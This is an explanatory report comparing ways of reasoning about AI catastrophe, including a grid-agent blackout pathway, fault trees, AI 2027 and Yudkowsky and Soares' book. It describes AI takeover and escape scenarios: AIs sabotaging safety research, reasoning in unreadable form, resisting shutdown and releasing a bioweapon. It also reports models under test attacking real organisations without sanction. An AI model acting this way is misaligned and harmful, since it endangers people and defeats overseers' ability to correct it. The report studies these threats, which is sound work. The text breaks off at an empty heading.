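# Reasoning about AI catastrophe from scenarios and from mechanisms

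## Two ways of reasoning about AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe would be a disaster on the scale of a great war or a pandemic, with an AI system among its main causes. None has happened, so people who want to foresee one can't study past cases as epidemiologists study past outbreaks, and have to reason about what might happen instead. Some write stories, usually about a future AI far more capable than any human. Others take a particular system that engineers have built or could build, and trace step by step how it might do great harm. Some of the best-known writers on the subject think they can predict the outcome but not the route to it. The approach someone trusts tends to affect what they want done, such as halting the most advanced models or installing backup pumps at a waterworks.

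### One blackout, told twice

An AI agent (a program that pursues a task by choosing its own actions) might damage a power grid. A story about this danger might run as follows. In 2031 a laboratory trains a system that reasons better than its makers in every field. For months the system appears to behave well while secretly copying itself to computers abroad. One night in January it cuts the power across a continent and ruins equipment that takes years to replace. The blackout also disables the telephones of the staff who could have shut the system down in the autumn.

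The other version starts from a machine that somebody has described. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, presents GridDebugAgent, which runs on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The agent receives a network in trouble, for instance one with voltages more than 5 per cent from their nominal value or lines carrying more than their rated load. It works in rounds, up to 50 of them. In each round it can query the network, propose an action such as switching a line or adjusting a generator, and read the result. Software validates the action, applies it and runs one load-flow calculation, which gives the voltages and currents at which the network settles. All of this happens in a simulation. If a utility gave such an agent the same tools on a live grid, a disaster would need at least these steps:

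1. The utility lets the agent act without waiting for a human operator.
2. The agent gets a false picture of the network, from a failed sensor or from someone's tampering, or misreads a true one.
3. It chooses an action that pushes other lines past their limits, and the validation software lets the action through.
4. Overloaded lines disconnect, their load shifts to neighbouring lines, and the failure spreads faster than operators can stop it.
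5. The blackout covers a wide area and lasts long enough to kill people.

Evidence can count for or against each step. The first step does not hold for GridDebugAgent, though *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a shift in power-system research from models that only analyse towards agents that take part in planning, operations and restoration. The third step depends on how good the checks are. A single load-flow calculation gives the settled state but not the swings before it, so a utility would want further checks before letting an agent control a circuit breaker.

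The fourth step has precedents without AI. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) recounts how, in the Italian blackout of 2003, the power failure spread into the communication system and the cascade grew because each network depended on the other. For the fifth step, Lloyd's (2015), the London insurance market, reported that experts expected a blackout across 15 US states to bring more deaths as health and safety systems failed, port closures, water shortages as electric pumps stopped, and chaos in transport. The evidence is thinnest at this end of the chain, where the harm is greatest. The Lloyd's blackout was modelled, while the actual cyberattack on Ukraine's grid in 2015 cut off about 225,000 households.

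The January night is a *narrative scenario*, a story of how events might unfold, with actors, an order and often dates. The numbered list is a *risk pathway*, one causal chain from a source of danger to a harm. *Mechanism-based reasoning* means tracing such chains for a specified system and harm, and checking each step.

Someone could also predict the blackout without a scenario or a mechanism. They could argue that a mind far more intelligent than a human's would find a way to cause a blackout if it had reason to, and that our inability to guess how is no reassurance. This is an *endpoint argument*, which claims that people can predict an outcome without being able to predict the route to it. Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that arguments for a sudden AI takeover usually take this form. They rest on two general ideas, that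 high intelligence can go with almost any goal and that almost any goal gives a reason to seek power, and they typically leave out the physical route.

### The form of the reasoning and the system reasoned about

One of the two blackouts is a story about a superintelligence, and the other is an analysis of a kind of agent that engineers have already built. The debate often conflates the difference in form with the difference in subject. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, complain that AI safety researchers describe loss of control in "comparatively vague and *a priori* terms". They also complain that these researchers locate the danger in a misaligned superintelligence and overlook what current systems can do in cyberspace. A writer could answer either complaint without answering the other, since the first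 is about form and the second is about subject.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, had already gone some way to meeting the first. They drew a fault tree, a diagram that nuclear engineers use: the disaster stands at the top, and below it branch the events that would have to combine to produce it. Their disaster needs a superintelligence that has gained a decisive advantage over humanity and that also acts unsafely. Six conditions sit underneath, and all six must hold:

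- a machine can reach superintelligence by repeatedly improving itself;
- people build the "seed" AI that starts the process;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not arrive at safe goals on its own;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

This is a causal analysis of a superintelligence, specific enough to show where a safeguard could break the chain. Barrett and Baum deliberately leave open what the catastrophe consists of, so the tree details how a machine might gain the upper hand but includes almost nothing about what it would physically do next. They also assign no probabilities, because they judged many of the quantities too uncertain.

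Some scenarios involve present systems and no superintelligence. In *Business blackout* (Lloyd's, 2015), hackers damage 50 of the nearly 700 generators that supply the north-eastern United States. The damage sets off a wider blackout that leaves 93 million people without power and costs the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

Dubber and Lazar's own study is a causal analysis of a near-term military agent that plans and carries out cyberattacks by itself. They take a standard seven-stage model of a cyberattack and find existing AI tools that can do the work of every stage except the last, in which the attacker decides how and when to act on the goal. For that stage, they call a reliable autonomous planner only "a technical possibility". They expect states to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threats to those services have coercive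 force.

Later tests provide evidence about the weak link. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that Anthropic's model had failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them. The link is therefore stronger than it was in 2025 for badly protected targets, but it is still unclear whether it holds for a well-defended grid.

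The remaining combination, a story about superintelligence, is the most familiar. Its best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated events, published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues.

| | Superintelligence | Present or near-term system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story | *AI 2027*: a dated account of a race to superintelligence | Lloyd's: hackers damage 50 generators and black out the US north-east |
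| Causal analysis | Barrett and Baum: a fault tree with six conditions for catastrophe | Dubber and Lazar: the stages of a cyberattack, each checked against existing AI tools |

A writer can move an argument from one row to another. Chin takes a published takeover story and redraws it as a flowchart, in which a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons and drones and humanity dies out. The flowchart adds no evidence, and nearly all the places to intervene are still at the very beginning, before anyone builds the system. In Chin's flowchart for a cyberattack with a present-day kind of model, people can intervene at three points, by limiting the model, strengthening the defences or containing the damage. In these examples, the opportunities to intervene depend more on the threat being described than on whether it is presented as a story or a flowchart.

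The object also includes more than the AI. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, separates a "central system", which does the thinking, from the "peripheral systems" through which it acts, such as weapons, laboratories or words. An intelligence with no connection to the world harms nobody, however clever it is. Both blackouts above pass through the same grid, and a sturdier grid would help against either. (It might not help enough against the first, which is where believers in the endpoint argument would object.)

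### Terms

The word "scenario" causes a lot of needless disagreement. Futurists use it to mean a story about how things might go. Risk engineers mean something closer to a chain of steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) defines scenario building as setting out plausible causal pathways from hazard to harm, after which analysts estimate the likelihood and size of each step. Insurers fall in between, since Lloyd's tells a story and then puts a price on it. A critic who dismisses "mere scenarios" and an engineer who asks for more of them may want the same thing. From here on, this report calls the story a narrative scenario and the chain a risk pathway.

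A *superintelligence* is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", a definition Sotos quotes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A program that excels in only one field, such as a pocket calculator or protein-folding software, does not qualify, and Sotos calls it a "savant". A *near-term system* is a computational system that people use now or could build from known parts without a new scientific advance. Dubber and Lazar's agent qualifies as near-term only if they are right that the remaining work is mostly joining existing tools together.

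*Catastrophe* here means harm on the scale of a great war or pandemic, short of extinction unless otherwise stated. Other writers use different thresholds. Chin's examples are several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, covers events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The Lloyd's blackout would cause more than 200 times the damage California's threshold requires and might still fall short of Chin's, so two people can disagree about "catastrophic risk" while agreeing on the facts. *Existential catastrophe* means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

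*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot promptly stop. The system need not be superintelligent. This definition fits what Chin calls sudden loss of control better than the gradual kind, in which AI takes over so much work that people slowly lose their say in how society runs. The gradual kind could happen even if every operator got what they asked for.

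### From Bostrom's book to the incidents of 2026

Speculation about machines more intelligent than their makers goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became the standard reference. It combines general arguments with illustrative stories. In one that Sotos retells, a hostile superintelligence designs a microbe and recruits or tricks human accomplices into making it. Barrett and Baum took the idea of a decisive strategic advantage from the same book. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities, turned attention to accidents that engineers could study in existing machine learning systems.

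The two approaches clashed in 2025. *AI 2027* appeared in April, and in the same month the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI would spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to manage it. In September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the endpoint argument at book length. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned attacks on real people or organisations by two models under test, with Anthropic's Mythos 5 involved in 17. These incidents gave both scenario writers and analysts real events to check their work against, though none was a catastrophe.

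### Five questions for each case

A dated story and a fault tree have little in common on the page. The same five questions apply to both:

- What goes in? It may be measurements, past incidents, expert judgement or plain assumption. Barrett and Baum took the structure of their tree from published writing on superintelligence, so its foundations are as good as that literature and no better.
- What does the author conclude? Lloyd's describes its attack as "severe, yet plausible", which is a much weaker claim than that it will happen.
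- What could show the reasoning wrong? For the grid agent, a trial in which operators feed it false readings and the checks catch every bad action would count heavily against the third step. A dated story can at least miss its dates. An endpoint argument offers far fewer such tests before the end arrives.
- What does it leave out? Chin grants that each flowchart covers only one way for a harm to come about. Jackson and colleagues add that the classical engineering methods assume that analysts can list the ways a system might fail in advance, which suits a reactor better than a general-purpose AI. Blocking every pathway on a list is therefore not proof of safety.
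- What action does it recommend, and would that action still be worth taking if the analysis were mistaken? Dubber and Lazar ask governments for backup equipment that works without computers. That would be useful in a long blackout whatever had caused it, whereas a halt to AI development costs a great deal if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

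## AI 2027: a dated story used as a forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a story about an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems overtake human beings during 2027. A small group of forecasters published it in April 2025. The story moves almost month by month, with charts of computing power and revenue beside the text, and has two endings. In the ending the forecasters thought more likely, AI kills nearly everybody in 2030. They offered the story as a forecast that people could later judge right or wrong, so it is a good case for asking how much people can learn about the future from a detailed story.

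### How the authors built it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027. He had used the same method in August 2021 to write "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of AI's future. More than a year before ChatGPT came out, he correctly predicted that models would reason in writing before answering, that the US would limit exports of AI chips, and that training runs would cost $100 million. He was less accurate about society, predicting that propaganda systems would divide the internet into ideological territories by the mid-2020s.

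Eli Lifland, a co-author, described how the new story was made in *50* (2026), an episode of Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The group wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The blogger Scott Alexander, who says in *Introducing AI 2027* that he volunteered part-time, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

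Five supporting forecasts accompanied the story, covering computing power, security, when AI automates coding, how fast progress goes after that, and what goals AI systems might acquire. Some of them directly shaped the story. For the AI's goals, the authors listed every hypothesis they could think of and wrote the one they found most likely into the plot. But the forecasts of dates and speeds came late in the work, when moving the plot by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. According to Lifland, they affected the spacing of some milestones but mainly set out the authors' reasoning. The year in the title came from Kokotajlo's judgement in 2024, before the published model existed.

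### The step at which AI takes over AI research

The plot depends on a feedback loop in which OpenBrain builds AI that is good at AI research, the AI speeds up the research, and the faster research produces better AI. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only progress from better algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates is about half of all AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power.

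In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. In January 2027, a model called Agent-2 raises it to 3. In March, its successor, Agent-3, can do any coding task OpenBrain's best engineer can do. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Even so, the multiplier only reaches 4, because experiments still take time and Agent-3 is poor at judging which ones are worth running. OpenBrain therefore uses these copies to build training exercises for the skills Agent-3 lacks, and by December 2027 it has a superintelligence.

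AI 2027 doesn't assume that such a loop runs forever. If human researchers would hit diminishing returns after 5 to 10 years, AIs with a multiplier of 100 would hit the same limits after 18 to 37 days.

International politics speeds up AI development. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so China is only months behind. Meanwhile the AIs drift from what their makers intended. Agent-3 tries to look good to OpenBrain, and Agent-4's goals conflict with human ones. Staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

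In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4. Robots build factories that build more robots, and the United States and China agree to hand power to a joint AI without realising that both their systems are misaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend). Once the machines no longer need people, they release a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee gains a few months, and OpenBrain switches to a safer design, which happens to work. Humanity survives, though a few people may hold a great deal of power.

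### What they claim for it

Lifland thinks the title led many readers to focus on the year. In a November 2025 note, the authors explain that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or beats people at nearly all mental work). Their medians were later, so they thought AGI would probably arrive after 2027. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was around 2031. The authors trust the story more up to the end of 2026, where they mostly extended existing trends. For 2027, they thought progress could be about five times faster or slower than in the story.

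Their confidence also varies across the plot. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to choose the most likely course for the big things, such as whether the AIs are misaligned and how far governments get involved, and then filled in details they knew were improbable. He recalls giving the specific goals of the story's AI a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. The likelier ending finishes with a misaligned AI killing all humans. Even if the story's earlier events came true, Lifland thinks a misaligned AI would be less than 50 per cent likely to do this, and many of his co-authors were close to 50 per cent when they wrote.

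AI 2027 doesn't simply use the most likely event at every point, because doing so can produce an improbably uneventful story. If an extraordinary event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, a writer who always chose the most likely outcome would never include it, yet the chance of it happening at least once in two years is about 52 per cent.

### What detail costs

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable. Every future in which A and B both happen is a future in which A happens, so

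P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

If a story contains ten independent details, each 90 per cent likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 35 per cent (0.9^10). If each is 80 per cent likely, the chance is about 11 per cent. *AI 2027* contains far more than ten details, and many are much less likely than that, so the chance that events will match it exactly is practically zero.

But the details of a good story are not independent. P(A and B) equals P(A) times the probability of B *given A*, and in a coherent plot each event makes the next more likely. Joe Carlsmith's staged argument about power-seeking AI, covered in the next section, multiplies probabilities this way. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that AI progress is fast. If it is fast, each of the ten details has a 98 per cent chance, and if it is slow, each has an 18 per cent chance. Each detail is still 90 per cent likely, but the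 chance of all ten is about 74 per cent instead of 35 per cent.

Lifland describes a correlation between how early AI automates coding and how soon superintelligence follows. If AI automates coding early, it must have taken less computing power and fewer new ideas than people feared, so the remaining distance to superintelligence is probably short too. The correlation also means that the story's predictions can fail together. If AI research turns out to be hard to automate, most of the plot after 2026 would be wrong.

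Few people care whether Chinese spies strike in February or in May, compared with whether something like this could end in disaster. The probability of disaster is the sum of the probabilities of all the separate stories that end in it. A single story might have one chance in a thousand, but if 300 equally likely and mutually exclusive variants end the same way, that outcome has a 30 per cent chance. Showing that one story is improbable is therefore very little evidence against its ending. Listing many ways to reach disaster also proves little, unless somebody counts the stories that end harmlessly too.

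*Catastrophe through Chaos*, a personal post by a member of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, describes many possible routes to catastrophe. Its author imagines several AI companies within months of each other, governments with no plan, and everyone making decisions under time pressure. The disaster could then be a war between states, a pandemic started on purpose, a company or a country seizing power, or an AI that nobody controls. The author admits to having no exact story and says this makes it hard to know what to work on. A broad class of stories is more likely to include what actually happens than any one story in it, but it gives people less idea of what to prepare for.

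A fairer way to criticize a story for its details is to change them one at a time and concentrate on the ones that would change the ending. The biological weapon in *AI 2027* is replaceable, since AIs that already ran the world would have other ways to kill people. The AI's exact goals are replaceable too, as long as they conflict with ours. It matters more that Agent-3 stops reasoning in English and starts passing long lists of numbers back to itself, which people can't read. *AI 2027* grants that if the AIs that first automate research still reason mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

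### Why detail persuades

People do not automatically judge a story less likely when it has more details. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would also suspend relations. The geometric mean was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the suspension with an invasion. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although adding an invasion cannot make the event more likely. In a similar pair of questions about a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, the estimates were 0.22 per cent for the fall alone and 0.36 per cent for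 the fall with a sharp rise in oil prices.

Tversky and Kahneman published these results in 1983 and called the error the conjunction fallacy. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. The comparison shows that at least one average was wrong, but not which. Mentioning the invasion may have made a remote event feel too likely, or perhaps the forecasters who saw the bare question answered too low because they forgot the most obvious way for relations to break down, in which case the story corrected an oversight.

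Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which reports on years of predictions by 284 experts, gives evidence that working through detailed scenarios can inflate probability estimates. In his scenario exercises, specialists judged the chances of a few broad futures, such as whether Quebec would leave Canada, and then worked through more specific stories leading to each one. The futures were mutually exclusive and covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent. After the exercise, the specialists rated every future as more likely, and the probabilities added up to well over 100 per cent. The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and were otherwise his better forecasters, and the exercises did not make them more accurate. People who are good at imagining how things could happen seem especially prone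 to this error.

*AI 2027* was meant to be vivid. Lifland told AXRP that the group hoped a scenario would feel "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. A gifted writer worked to produce that feeling, and it is not evidence that the forecast is right.

Tversky and Kahneman's paper also offers a partial remedy. They asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65 per cent gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many *out of 100 men* belonged to each group, only 25 per cent made that mistake. A reader of the story can similarly picture 100 futures in which AI automates coding in 2027 and ask in how many China has already stolen the weights.

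### The case for writing it anyway

Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, once guessed at why so few people write concrete accounts of AI catastrophe. He suggested that people prefer vaguer stories because anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, and that it is unclear what anyone would do with the result. Somebody with the right background will spot an obvious error in any detailed story, which is demoralising, and critics may use the error against the author's whole view. The work is also slow and hard. Finally, many of the people most interested in the subject expect such a fast takeoff that they feel there is little to describe. These are mostly reasons why writing such a story is unpleasant, and only the doubt about its use counts against its value to other people.

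Writing *AI 2027* exposed a difficulty with slowing down AI development. *AI 2027* was meant to have a happy ending that did not depend on solving alignment in two or three months. Attempts to write one continued for some time, but none were believable because a longer pause needed more cooperation between governments than seemed plausible. In the published happy ending, people survive partly by luck. A month-by-month story has to specify who agrees to what, a detail that an abstract argument for slowing down can leave out.

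Concrete claims also let critics ask questions that they couldn't ask of a vague claim such as "AI might take over". Filan asked Lifland why a superintelligence that has effectively won by the end of 2027 waits until 2030 to act. Lifland answered that the machines are in no hurry and want to be sure that they can survive without people. He conceded that it might be odd for them to be so sure of their control over humans and so unsure of their own supplies, and that the authors hadn't thought much about the exact timing. Filan also asked why Agent-4 manages to align its successor almost on the first attempt when humans find alignment so hard. Lifland answered mainly that Agent-4 puts perhaps a thousand times as much thinking into the problem as the human researchers could. He also suggested that copying goals an AI already has may be easier than giving it new ones.

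Dated claims also invite rival dated claims, and both can be checked against events. *AI 2027* came with prizes for the best alternative scenarios, but fewer arrived than its authors had hoped. One reply, *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), by a critic who thinks the story is "way off", predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened beyond the hype of 2025 and that AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way. The first prediction already looks doubtful after the break-in at Hugging Face.

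### The dispute over the timeline model

AI 2027's timeline model, the part of the project that looks most like science, drew the most damaging criticism. It starts from work by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimates an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of coding task (in hours of skilled human work) that the system can finish with a given reliability, such as 50 or 80 per cent. According to AI 2027's summary of METR's figures from early 2025, the horizon had doubled every 7 months from 2019 to 2024 and every 4 months after that. The timeline model projects the horizon forward to the point at which an AI can replace the best human coder.

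Nearly everything depends on the shape of the curve. If each doubling takes as long as the last, growth is exponential. Lifland gave that a 45 per cent weight, gave another 45 per cent to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling is quicker than the one before, and left 10 per cent for something slower. In the superexponential case, if the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes a fraction r of its predecessor, infinitely many doublings fit into

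T + rT + r²T + … = T / (1 − r).

The 2025 model assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each doubling is only 1 per cent shorter, this takes 400 months, or more than 33 years. The formula doesn't include today's time horizon, so AI's current abilities hardly affect when the horizon becomes infinite.

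Titotal, a pseudonymous critic, made this insensitivity a central complaint in "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models" (June 2025). Titotal also objected that the curve had little theoretical support and fitted past data poorly, and that a graph the authors had circulated did not match their model. Titotal was right about the graph, which the authors later replaced. Lifland told AXRP that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found real faults, which led to changes in the model, but he rejected titotal's view that work of this kind has little value.

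Lifland defends the superexponential curve by arguing that AI will eventually beat the best human at tasks of every length. Its horizon will then be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. He adds that someone who can carry out a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many new things. This is a fair argument about what happens eventually, but it doesn't help decide between 2027 and 2053. To set the date, Lifland wrote down his intuitions about how hard the various jumps are, fitted a curve to them, and gave some weight to past data, so the precise-looking output depends heavily on one person's sense of difficulty.

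The group's later model replaces calendar time with "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, because spending and staff cannot keep growing at their present rate. Lifland now gives a 90 per cent probability to superexponential growth. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) says the method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would.

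### The record so far

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It converted each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast, and put the overall pace for 2025 at roughly 0.65. It judged most of the descriptive passages to be on schedule.

| Subject | In the story | In fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
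| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Top US company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The bug-fixing forecast was further off than it looks, because AI 2027 started from a score of 72 per cent and the best model made about a fifth of the predicted gain. METR's coding horizon, at 80 per cent reliability, was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve readers first saw.

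The headline figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent of the predicted pace and a median of 84 per cent. The AI Futures Project preferred to average by category, which gave a lower figure and so made its forecast look less accurate. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the stretch from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff would move it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

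The forecast dates moved later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. A July 2025 revision made the model's median date for a superhuman coder 1.5 years later. By the time of the AXRP interview, recorded in early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, although he still gave about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Progress then sped up, and in April 2026 AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. (This means AI that a leading company would keep using for coding even if the alternative was to lay off all its human software engineers.) In August, Lifland and colleagues reported slightly shorter timelines again.

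Another METR report led the group to move its dates earlier again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but disagrees with the group about whether an AI that can fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. He puts the chance somewhat below 50 per cent. He also reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and is calling for a pause.

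A median that moves by well over a year in a single quarter is a weak basis for any plan that depends on the date being right, though these swings don't discredit the forecasters, who said they would revise in both directions. thezvi similarly concludes that a plan fails if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would leave, or if it has no fallback in case superintelligence comes later.

### Right about pace, right about causes

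The grading mostly tests whether AI has progressed as fast as the story predicted. Revenue, computing power and benchmark scores could all have risen on schedule without the feedback loop at the centre of the plot, in which AI speeds up AI research, because people were still doing most of the research in 2025. The same figures also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a useful technology that will spread at a manageable speed.

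Benchmarks are also limited as evidence because people disagree about how much the scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can therefore expect the same scores and still disagree by years about when AI will match humans. Its author doesn't think forecasters as a group should change their views much after overestimating progress in 2025.

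Some of the scenario's causal claims can be checked against later evidence. AI 2027 predicted that coding would improve first and that companies would push it hardest. By early 2026, AI was helping a good deal with coding and less with the rest of AI research. The scenario also put OpenBrain well ahead of its American rivals, which matters for the ending because a company with a long lead has time to stop and check its models. The leading company's real advantage is smaller than in the story, and with a lead of two months or less, the committee's vote would achieve little unless the other companies slowed down too.

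The evidence is weakest for the loop itself. In the story, AI speeds up algorithmic research by half in early 2026 and by 90 per cent at the end of that year. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. AI 2027 came out before this result, and the AI Futures Project has since said that its estimate for early 2025 was too high. Its estimate for the end of 2025 is about where the story started. When Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. Research as a whole would still speed up by much less than that, because experiments have to wait for computing power.

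Almost nothing in the 2025 record is evidence about the later causes in the scenario. The grading so far doesn't cover the step from misaligned goals to a deliberate takeover, or the claim that competition would stop people from reacting to warnings. The AI Futures Project expects that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to be very confident about whether the takeoff will begin in 2027.

The group's forecasting has moved closer to the causal question. Lifland and colleagues now prefer a method that starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They subtract 1 from the speed-up (so 1.2 becomes 0.2), estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extrapolate to the level at which AI could replace the programmers. This tracks the first link of the loop directly, unlike revenue or benchmark scores. But controlled trials are rare, and most other figures are programmers'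 own impressions, which METR's trial gave reason to distrust. A reader commenting on the grading noted that the reported speed-ups from a single Anthropic model ranged from 30 to 700 per cent.

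## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: predicting the end without the route

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote out a sequence of events and invited people to check it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody can know such a sequence in advance. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), they argue that if anyone makes a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone, and that we can be confident of this without being able to say how it will happen. Yudkowsky has been warning about superintelligence for well over a decade. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that Yudkowsky co-founded.

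The claim is conditional, and they want governments to make sure the condition never comes true. Without an aggressive policy response, according to MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's research leadership would put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90 per cent. (*The Problem* is an online introduction that MIRI wrote independently of the book, and it spells out many of the same steps.)

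### The argument in steps

As a list of premises, the argument looks roughly like this:

1. AI has no ceiling at the human level, and if companies keep going they will build a superintelligence.
2. A system that can finish long and difficult projects will act as if it has goals, and will keep steering towards them when something gets in the way.
3. Developers can't choose those goals with present methods, so the AI will pursue things nobody asked for.
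4. Almost any such goal gives the AI a reason to take resources that people need, and to stop people from switching it off or changing it.
5. In a conflict with humanity, a superintelligence would win.

So if anyone builds one this way, everyone dies.

The evidence about how far AI can surpass humans comes mostly from narrow tasks. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and became far stronger than any human in three days. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The birth canal also limits the size of a human brain, whereas a company can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

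MIRI uses "goal" to mean a fixed target that a system pursues with flexible tactics, whether or not it has desires or feelings. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, always plays to win and changes its plan at once when an opponent blocks it. MIRI thinks that any system able to complete long projects in an unpredictable world needs the same combination. If an AI is trying to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall. So is someone who tries to shut the AI down, which gives it a reason to resist even if it has no instinct for self-preservation.

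Soares argued on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that the goals would be wrong because companies grow AIs rather than craft them. Engineers write the training procedure, but they don't understand what it produces. When ChatGPT flattered users too much, OpenAI had no line of code to delete, so it added an instruction to stop, which Soares says largely didn't work. His main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, and a taste for sugar and fat once helped them do that, but humans with modern technology invented Doritos and birth control. MIRI adds that many of the problems won't appear until an AI is too powerful to correct, so developers would have to solve them on the first try.

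The evolutionary analogy is weaker than it sounds because developers, unlike natural selection, can look ahead. They choose the training data, test the result and start again if they don't like it. It is an open question whether that is enough to align an AI. Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle: how difficult alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

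The first four premises are claims about causes, and researchers can investigate them one by one. But the premise that a superintelligence would win predicts a result without describing the events that would produce it.

### What the story is for

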